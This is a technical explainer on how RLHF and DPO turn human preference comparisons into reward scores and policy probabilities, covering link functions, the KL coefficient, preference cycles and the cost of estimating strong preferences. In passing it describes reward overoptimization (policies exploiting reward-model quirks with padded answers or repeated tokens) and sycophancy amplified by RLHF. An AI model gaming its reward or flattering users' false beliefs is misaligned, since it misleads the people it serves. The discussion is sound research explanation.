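# How the mapping between scores and probabilities shapes what a reward signal teaches a language model

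## How preference data becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. People often cannot write down what makes an answer good, but they can pick the better of two, and RLHF needs only that choice. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

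Comparisons reflect probabilities, such as a three-in-four chance that a reader prefers one answer to another. The reward model turns these probabilities into scores, and training then turns the scores into new probabilities that the language model will give each answer. The new probabilities can be very different from the original ones. With ordinary settings, if three in four readers prefer one answer to another, the language model can end up giving the preferred answer rather than the other almost every time.

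### From a comparison to a score

Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested its method on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and such a label. Raters disagree, so the label reflects an underlying win probability p, which *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines as the chance that a randomly drawn human rater prefers the first answer to the second.

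The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, explains these probabilities by giving every answer a hidden score r. Only the difference between two scores matters:

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The S-shaped function σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. Solving for the scores gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B)

The left-hand side is the log-odds, or logit, of A winning. If the scores are equal, A has an even chance. A lead of 1.10 gives A a 75% chance, because 75% is odds of 3 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. A lead of 2.20 gives A a 90% chance. Azar and colleagues note that such a score can be read as an Elo rating, which chess players use to predict results. The logistic function is one of several link functions. The general formula divides the score difference by a noise scale s, set here to 1.

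The reward model is the network that estimates these scores. In the usual design, according to Lambert, it is a language model with a small extra layer that reads the model's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and puts out a single number. Training minimises the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a rater chooses A over B, but the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. The model gives A a 43% chance of winning, so the loss is 0.85. A training step raises A's score and lowers B's. The gradient on each score has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to B winning, here 0.57. It would have been 0.05 if the model had already given A a 95% chance.

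If four raters compare the same two answers and three choose A, three comparisons push A's score up relative to B's and one pushes it down. These pushes balance when the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.75, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.10. Azar and colleagues point out that if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows.

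### From a score to a policy

The language model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y gives the probability π(y) of the whole answer. The formulas omit the prompt because they apply to each prompt separately. The reference policy π₀ is the same model before preference training.

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

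(average score of the policy's answers) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers the policy produces, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The KL coefficient λ sets how strongly training penalizes drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

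This problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy therefore reweights the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

The exponential comes from the logarithm in the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves this by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, which requires r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer. If it were not, moving some probability from an answer with a low value to one with a high value would improve the objective. So if one answer scores 1.10 more than another, its penalty term must also be 1.10 larger, which at λ = 0.1 means its log-ratio must be 11 larger.

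Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution differently. They rewrite the objective as λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence between π and π⋆. The policy does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when π equals π⋆.

A very large λ leaves the reference policy almost unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as λ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference policy could already give. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero regardless of its score.

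### The two conversions combined

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ). Under the Bradley–Terry model the score difference is the log-odds of p. Putting one into the other gives

π⋆(A)/π⋆(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/λ)

Training thus multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/λ. Azar and colleagues' general solution yields this formula when the reward is the log-odds. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) describes the same change as multiplying the reference policy by a preference distribution raised to the power 1/λ.

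When p = 0.75, the raters' odds are 3 to 1. The factor is 3^(1/λ), which is 3 at λ = 1, 9 at λ = 0.5, and 59,049 at λ = 0.1.

| Win probability p | Score difference | Factor at λ = 1 | Factor at λ = 0.5 | Factor at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives them equally often. At λ = 1, the trained policy gives A 75% of the time, the same rate at which raters choose it. This rises to 90% at λ = 0.5 and 99.998% at λ = 0.1. The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference gives A only 10% of the time, training at λ = 1 raises that to 25%, so the answer most raters prefer is still the rarer one. At λ = 0.5, the trained policy gives both answers equally often, and at λ =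 0.1 it gives A more than 99.9% of the time.

Scores enter the solution only through r/λ, so multiplying every score by a constant c has the same effect as dividing λ by c. For example, making the scores ten times as large with λ = 1 leads to the same policy as using the original scores with λ = 0.1. The size of the scores matters only relative to λ, so a value of λ means little unless one knows the unit of the scores. In the Bradley–Terry fit with s = 1, one point of score is one unit of log-odds, but any later rescaling changes this unit.

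Scores also have no natural zero. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the win probabilities nor the optimal policy. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within prompts cannot show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

Scaling the reward is equivalent to scaling 1/λ at the optimum, but this may not hold in real training runs. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a developer trains a policy to the optimum, makes the result the new reference, and trains again on the same reward. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/λ), so k rounds should produce the same policy as a single run with λ/k. In the paper's experiments, the two methods matched on the reward model's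 score, but resetting the reference gave a significantly higher true reward than using the smaller coefficient. The formula cannot explain this difference, and the paper looks for the cause in the dynamics of optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues write β for the quantity called λ here, and Azar and colleagues write τ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also uses τ and calls it a temperature, a word that elsewhere can mean the noise scale s.

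### Reaching the optimum by sampling

Developers cannot compute π⋆ directly because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Developers instead sample answers, score them and adjust the network's weights step by step.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this, subtracts the KL penalty from each sampled answer's score and compares the result with a second network's prediction. It makes answers that beat the prediction more likely and the others less likely, and limits how much one batch can change the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

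Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from an existing model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. Only the ranking of the scores affects which answer is returned, not their spacing. In the dialogue experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the benefit of drawing more answers levelled off at about 128.

Most RLHF implementations still used the KL penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, but many developers switched it off when they adapted the code to reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer. With λ = 0, the exponential formula no longer sets a stopping point short of the top-scoring answers, so how far the policy moves depends on the optimiser and on when training ends.

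### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the exponential solution and solves it for the score:

r(y) = λ log(π⋆(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z

Any score function can therefore be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The term with Z is still intractable, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference. Substituting the expression into the logistic loss makes Z disappear:

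loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

The DPO coefficient β equals λ/s in general, and so equals λ here. The implicit reward of an answer y is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), a score that is positive if the policy makes y more likely than the reference does and negative if it makes y less likely. Rafailov and colleagues show that this form loses no generality if the reference gives every answer some probability, because every Bradley–Terry score function then equals some policy's implicit reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

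Each comparison now updates the policy directly. The update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, scaled by β times the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer wins. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and this probability is one half. It shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

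"Direct Preference Optimization" used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, if a policy's implicit rewards correspond to a 75% win probability, the policy has shifted the odds between the two answers by a factor of 59,049, as shown in the table. Such settings also have side effects that do not appear in the derivation.

According to Azar and colleagues, DPO and RLHF share an optimum when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model reaches the minimum of its own loss. In practice, the data and the optimiser affect how close each method gets to that optimum, and their results differ. Rafailov and colleagues used both methods, with PPO as the optimiser for RLHF, to train models to summarise Reddit posts. In GPT-4's comparisons with summaries written by people, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. In a simpler task, continuing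 film reviews in a positive tone, DPO reached a higher reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Lambert reports that several later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead.

### When the score and the quality part

The reward model only estimates what people want, so a policy's score can keep rising while its true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer track quality. Typical results are long, confident answers that help no more than shorter ones, or rare tokens repeated because the reward model has a quirk that raises their score.

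Both conversions affect this risk. The same exponential applies to errors in score differences and to real preferences, so a reward model that wrongly puts an answer 1.10 ahead also multiplies its odds by 59,049 at λ = 0.1. A larger λ limits the damage from such errors but also weakens the effect of the preferences that the reward model has right.

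## The link function and the unit in which scores are measured

The right link function depends on why raters disagree. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) describes the usual assumption that every answer has one true score, and that each rater adds a personal bias to it and picks the answer with the higher total. Under this assumption, the same rater would always make the same choice, so the win probability comes entirely from not knowing which rater will respond.

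Under this assumption, A beats B when its lead in true score is larger than the biases' tilt towards B. The link function is the cumulative distribution of that tilt. If the biases follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, so does their difference, and the link is the normal cumulative distribution function Φ. Thurstone proposed this model in 1927, and statisticians call its link the probit. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on one side, their difference has a logistic distribution and the link is the sigmoid σ. With the noise scale s written out, the two links are

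logistic: p = σ((r(A) − r(B))/s)

probit: p = Φ((r(A) − r(B))/s)

The logistic version is consistent because independent Gumbel biases with a common scale make the bias differences A–B, B–C and A–C all logistic. A–C is the sum of the other two differences, and adding two independent logistic variables doesn't give a logistic variable. But Sun and colleagues point out that A–B and B–C aren't independent, because both contain B's bias.

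The model treats a rater who misread an answer the same way as one who wants something different. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a shared truth. A large s can therefore result from careless raters, a hard question or a real difference in values.

### What comparisons leave open

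Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the win probabilities unchanged. Multiplying the scores and s by the same factor also leaves them unchanged, because the link function depends only on the ratio (r(A) − r(B))/s. Comparisons therefore determine score differences only as multiples of s. Reward models normally use s = 1, so reward is measured in units of rater noise.

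This matters when some prompts are harder to judge than others. Suppose a good answer's true score is 2.20 higher than a mediocre one's, both on a coding question and on a request for a poem. The coding raters have s = 1 and choose the good answer 90% of the time. The poetry raters have s = 2 and choose it 75% of the time. A reward model with s fixed at 1 learns a difference of 2.20 for the code and 1.10 for the poem. At λ = 0.5, training then multiplies the good answer's odds over the mediocre one by 81 on the coding question and by 9 on the poem.

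In *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) likens the fixed scale to a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Sun suggests training a second function to estimate how hard each answer is to judge, and dividing the score difference by that estimate. Comparisons within a prompt can't determine this function, because doubling both the scores and the noise for one prompt leaves its win probabilities unchanged. The estimate would therefore depend on how the network generalises from other prompts.

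When data is sparse, the learned scores depend even more on the network. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard that compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, so that each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A preference dataset typically compares each answer only once. If every answer had its own free score, fitting a single win would push the winner's lead towards infinity. A reward model learns a finite lead, whose size depends on how the network shares information among similar answers and on when training stops.

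Raters could also compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another, which would fix the prompts' constants relative to each other. Sun and colleagues tried this with simulated raters. They took the true scores from an existing reward model and added random errors to the labels. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better answers in best-of-N sampling than those trained on same-prompt pairs. Best-of-N only ranks answers to the same prompt, so the constants themselves cannot explain the gain. The gain was largest when the two answers to a prompt had similar scores, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten answers. This is probably because the label for two similar answers is nearly random, so a model learns little from it.

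### Logistic and probit scores near certainty

Comparing the logistic and probit links requires a common unit. Multiplying the probit scores by 1.63 makes p = 0.75 correspond to a lead of 1.10 under both links.

| Win probability p | Logistic lead | Probit lead | Policy factor at λ = 1, logistic | Policy factor at λ = 1, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3 | 3 |
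| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.79 | 99 | 44 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 5.03 | 999 | 153 |

The logistic and probit links barely differ for probabilities up to about 0.9. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the logistic lead but only 1.24 to the probit lead. At λ = 1, these increases multiply the policy's odds by about 10 and 3.5, respectively. At λ = 0.1, they multiply the odds by about 11 billion and 250,000.

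The difference comes from the tails of the two noise distributions. Close to certainty, each tenfold cut in the losing answer's chance adds about 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, to the score lead under logistic noise. Gaussian noise produces extreme values much more rarely, so the same cut requires a smaller increase in the lead, and that increase keeps shrinking as p approaches 1.

Telling a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999 takes hundreds of comparisons of the same pair, which preference datasets rarely contain, so in this range the score depends more on the link than on the data. Sun and colleagues show that the logistic link also magnifies small errors in the probability by a factor of about 1/(p(1 − p)). An error of one percentage point shifts the score difference by about 0.05 at p = 0.75 and by about 1 at p = 0.99. They conclude that raters should compare answers with fairly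 close scores. Their cross-prompt results show that the scores can also be too close, which favours pairs that differ clearly but not overwhelmingly.

### How far each comparison moves the network

The logistic loss pushes each score with a strength equal to the probability the model gives the rejected answer, so the push weakens as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Its strength is 0.50 when the scores are equal, 0.25 when the chosen answer leads by 1.10, 0.10 at a lead of 2.20, and 0.01 at 4.60. It never reaches zero, so if every label for a pair favors the same answer, training keeps widening the gap, but at a slowing rate.

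Under the logistic link, the push on each score also never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of a wrong label, while the push under the probit link has no upper limit. When a label contradicts a prediction made with 99.9% confidence, the push is 0.999 under the logistic link and about 2.1 under the probit link, in the units of the table above.

Training changes scores only by changing the network's weights. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, found that the size of this change also depends on how differently the network represents the two answers. The last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state h. For the weights in this layer, the size of the gradient is exactly

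(probability given to the rejected answer) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

The second factor is the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound of the same form, and to do so they assume that answers with similar representations also have similar derivatives. In their measurements, pairs with nearly the same score gap had larger gradients when their representations were further apart.

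This weakens the signal from subtle mistakes. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request have very different representations, while a correct program and a copy with one wrong line have similar ones. Of the four categories in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between representations and the smallest average gradients.

The correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a running average of the distances in recent batches, divided by the pair's own distance. Xie and colleagues tested it on two small models and two datasets, with 80,000 training pairs from each. Accuracy on the reasoning category rose in all four settings:

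| Base model | Training data | Standard loss | NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% |

Accuracy averaged over all four categories rose by one to two points, but some categories got worse. The Llama model trained on Skywork data lost 2.2 points on ordinary chat and 1.1 on safety. Xie and colleagues also looked at the pairs on which the Gemma models trained with and without NormBT disagreed. The gains were clearest among pairs with small distances, as their explanation predicts.

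Label smoothing, which replaces hard labels with softer ones, shrinks the push for all pairs regardless of their distance. It lowered the Gemma model's reasoning accuracy on Unified-Feedback from 75.4% to 72.3%, and adding NormBT raised it to 81.0%. NormBT is sensitive to how it is implemented. Without the running average, overall accuracy in the same setting was 67.8%, compared with 72.3% for the standard loss. Measuring distance by cosine similarity (the angle between the representations) also scored slightly below the standard loss.

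NormBT also chose better answers in best-of-N sampling, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The judge was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, and the tested models' training pairs came from the same dataset, so it may share some of their biases.

If the network can represent scores that reproduce every win probability, NormBT's weights don't affect the optimum, because the pushes on each pair balance at the same lead whatever the pair's weight. The weights then affect only how quickly and how closely a real network approaches those scores. If the network can't represent such scores, the weights also change the compromise that training reaches.

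### When no set of scores fits

Score differences add up, so if A leads B by 1.10 and B leads C by 1.10, then A leads C by 2.20. Under the logistic link, a lead of 1.10 corresponds to a 75% preference and a lead of 2.20 to 90%. So if 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, 90% must prefer A to C. If only 80% do, no scores can reproduce all three percentages, even though the majorities agree on the order A, B, C. Under the probit link, the required figure would be 91%.

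Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into an exact test. For any three answers, the test adds the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. Scores that reproduce the preferences exist only if this sum is zero for every set of three answers. In the example, the sum is 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.39 = 0.81.

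Circular preferences fit a single set of scores even less well. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The log-odds of these three preferences sum to 2.08, but the corresponding score differences must sum to zero. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the logistic loss is lowest when all three answers have the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

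Wills and colleagues define the "triangle-curl" as the average square of this sum over randomly drawn triples. If the network can represent any scores, its best achievable loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor, which can treat each pair separately, by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. For the circular preferences, with answers drawn at random and repeats allowed, this bound is 0.040 and the actual excess is 0.038. If all probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the excess also has a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, so a larger network cannot remove it. The same applies to DPO, whose implicit rewards are also scores. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from data to future work, so their theory does not show how serious the problem is in practice.

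When no set of scores fits the raters' preferences exactly, minimizing the logistic loss still produces a meaningful order. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a score that can be set independently for each answer, it ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking follows because, at the lowest loss, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. These averages depend on which alternatives raters saw. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that adding such near-duplicates can change the other answers' scores.

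Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, construct a case in which the compromise reverses the raters' average preference. Answers a and b are sycophantic, meaning that they agree with a user's false belief, while c and d correct it. The reference policy assigns the four answers probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The raters' preferences contain a cycle: c beats b 64% of the time, b beats d 98%, and d beats c 94%. Across all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, weighted by the reference probabilities, the log-odds favour agreement by 0.316 on average. The fitted scores are −0.274 for a, 0.024 for b, 0.145 for c and −0.281 for d, which favour correction by 0.066 on average.

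The Borda scores explain the result, since they put the answers in the same order as the fitted scores, with c at 53.6%, b at 50.6%, a at 43.2% and d at 43.1%. The log-odds favour agreement only because of one lopsided pair, b against d, which has log-odds of 3.89 but counts for much less in a Borda score, which averages win rates. By a plain count, agreeing answers win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting ones, so whether the fit has the wrong sign depends on whether the strength of a preference should count. The result also depends on which pairs raters see. If they had compared all four answers equally often, the order would have been b, d, c, a.

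Even a score gap this small can matter in training. At λ = 0.1, these scores lower the policy's rate of agreement from 60% to about 33%, so the misfit makes the policy less sycophantic in this example. If the two groups' labels are swapped, the raters' average log-odds favour correction, but training makes the policy more sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that errors in the fit can't change the sign if all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ and the average log-odds exceeds the average error in the fitted probabilities divided by δ(1 − δ). The 98% preference for b over d means δ can be at most 0.02, so the average error must be below about 0.6 percentage points to meet this condition. In experiments with public reward models, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing answers scored higher on average than corrections for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing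 a false belief. The experiments don't show how much of this comes from the raters' own bias and how much from a poor fit.

### When only the order has to be right

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often doesn't need accurate win probabilities. To choose the best of several answers, it only has to put them in the right order, so any increasing function of the true score works. Their argument doesn't require a particular link function, only that raters pick the better answer more reliably as the gap in quality grows.

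To test this, they compared the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier. The classifier takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the log-odds of this prediction serve as the score. They did more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets, and judged the results by best-of-N sampling with 500 answers per prompt. The simulated raters got 5% to 38% of labels wrong, depending on the noise setting. The classifiers generally selected better answers, even though the raters followed the logistic link exactly, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The classifiers' advantage grew as labels became noisier, while the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

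The Borda result helps explain why a classifier can compete with a Bradley–Terry model. A classifier estimates how often an answer wins against the alternatives that raters saw, which is the answer's Borda score. With unlimited data, both methods would put the answers to a prompt in the same order, but the spacing could differ. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B and the data for this prompt contain no other answers. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 2.20. The classifier scores A at 2.20 and B at −2.20, a lead of 4.40. Best-of-N returns A in both cases if both answers are among the samples. RLHF at λ = 1 multiplies A's odds against B by 9 with the Bradley–Terry scores and by 81 with the classifier's, so switching to the classifier has the same effect here as halving λ.

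The argument therefore holds for best-of-N sampling, the only use that Sun and colleagues tested. It also holds for RLHF as λ approaches zero, where the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answer. At any other λ, the exponential makes the policy's probabilities depend on the spacing of the scores. The argument also requires that a true order exists and that the fitted scores recover it. The raters with circular preferences have no such order, and in the sycophancy example the fitted score of a is just above that of d, although 87% of raters prefer d.

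## What a binary choice leaves out about preference strength

A binary choice shows which of two answers a rater prefers, but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of the preference from how often raters disagree, so a 60% majority becomes a small score difference and a 99% majority a large one. This works only if raters disagree less when the difference between the answers matters more.

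Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two comparisons where choice rates don't show how strong a preference is. In one, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly every rater picks the better answer in both comparisons, so Bradley–Terry assigns both the same score gap, which is 4.60 if 99% of raters do so. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and λ = 1, the trained policy then gives the worse answer 1% of the time on both prompts. Giving dangerous medical advice 1% of the time could do far more harm than making a spelling error at the same rate.

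### Win rates and importance

The same network answers every prompt, so a training step that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these trade-offs may be worth making, but deciding which requires knowing how much each example matters.

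Whitfill and Slocum prove that binary choices can't, in general, determine which model a developer prefers overall. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their choices produce identical datasets however many comparisons they make, so any training algorithm returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the model they like less.

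The proof assumes that every label matches the developer's true preference. If labels were noisy, but less noisy on important questions, win rates could reveal the missing weights. But as the spelling example shows, a win rate can instead reflect how easy it is to spot the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum add that each pair is usually compared only once, which isn't enough to measure a win rate.

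A 70% win rate is also ambiguous. Every rater may be unsure and choose A seven times in ten, or 70% of raters may always choose A and the rest always B. Bradley–Terry scores A 0.85 higher than B in both cases. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases, because only unsure raters would change their answers.

If the raters are split, the minority may care more. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B to each person in a 70% majority, and B is worth 10 more than A to each person in the minority. On average, B is worth 2.3 more, yet training at λ = 0.1 multiplies A's odds by about 4,800. Averaging requires a common scale for different people's preferences, and choosing one is a value judgement.

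Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda ranking that Bradley–Terry produces favours broadly acceptable answers over answers that a smaller group strongly supports. Many developers discard even more information by replacing several raters' labels with the majority vote before they fit the reward model, so a 51% majority produces the same label as a 99% majority.

### The number of comparisons a large lead requires

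Even if win rates did measure importance, large score differences would be expensive to estimate. Suppose n raters compare the same two answers. The share who choose A has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which the logistic link magnifies by the factor 1/(p(1 − p)) that Sun and colleagues derived. The standard error of the log-odds is therefore about

1 / √(n · p(1 − p))

For a standard error of 0.5, n must be 4/(p(1 − p)):

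| Win probability p | Score difference | Comparisons needed | Expected votes for the losing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 44 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 404 | 4 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 4,004 | 4 |

The growth comes from the need for dissenting votes, which are counted in the last column. The size of a majority can be estimated only from these votes, and near certainty it takes about four of them to reach a standard error of 0.5. With 16 comparisons at p = 0.99, there is an 85% chance that all 16 raters agree, in which case the best-fitting lead is infinite. Even a standard error of 0.5 isn't especially precise, because at λ = 0.1 a score error of that size changes the policy's odds by a factor of 148.

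Reward models don't need 404 ratings of every pair, because they pool information from similar answers. But the same factor, p(1 − p), still determines how much each comparison contributes. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) analyses a reward that is a weighted sum of an answer's features. With a large dataset, the variance of the estimated weights is the inverse of a matrix in which each comparison counts in proportion to p(1 − p). A comparison with p = 0.99 therefore counts about 1/25 as much as one with p = 0.5 and the same features.

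1/(p(1 − p)) equals exp(d) + 2 + exp(−d), where d is the score difference. Once d is large, each extra point of score multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7.

### Comparing answers with stronger opponents

The same exponential appears in theoretical guarantees for online RLHF, where the policy generates new answers during training and raters compare them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that all earlier guarantees under the Bradley–Terry model need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the reward range, the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. These proofs first bound the error in win probabilities, then convert it into an error in scores by dividing by p(1 − p).

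Chen and colleagues argue that this reflects a real weakness in how these methods choose comparisons. Several compare an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy or another fixed model. Suppose two new answers score 4.60 and 6.91 higher than a weak opponent's answer. They would beat it 99% and 99.9% of the time, and those rates are hard to tell apart. In a direct comparison, the second would beat the first 91% of the time.

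Their method, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent after each stage of training. Within a stage, the policy's answers compete with those of a fixed opponent, and the resulting policy becomes the next opponent. A bonus in the loss encourages the policy to explore answers that might have a high win rate against the opponent. Training against even a weak opponent can produce a policy that beats it by a constant amount of reward, so the number of stages only has to grow in proportion to the reward range.

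The resulting bound on the number of samples grows with the seventh power of the reward range, so doubling the range multiplies the bound by 128. Doubling the range would square a factor that is exponential in the range. The main proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that win probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features.

SE-POPO's measured gains are modest. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a reward model supplying the preferences. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for DPO repeated over the same rounds and 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rates were 40.1% for SE-POPO, 36.1% for DPO and 38.2% for XPO. These runs used a simplified version of the exploration bonus for speed.

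A separate experiment with DPO tested the choice of opponent more directly. In one version, both answers came from the latest policy, and in the other, one came from the initial model. After two rounds, the resulting policies had average rewards of −3.35 and −4.09, but both beat the initial model, a weak opponent, about 87% of the time.

Another option is to record how long raters take to choose. Sawarni and colleagues use a model from psychology in which evidence for the two answers accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. The stronger the preference, the faster this happens. With the threshold set to 1, a preference of strength v gives

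p = σ(2v) and average decision time = tanh(v)/v

When the win rate p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, a change of less than one percentage point, the average decision time falls by about a third. Sawarni and colleagues prove that adding response times makes the estimation error grow polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the size of the rewards. They also find improvements on synthetic data and in a task with images. The guarantee depends on the psychological model, and reading time can obscure decision time when answers are long.

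### Asking raters what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five raters for the most they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers from the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They did not actually pay. They reported that giving an amount made each pair take roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

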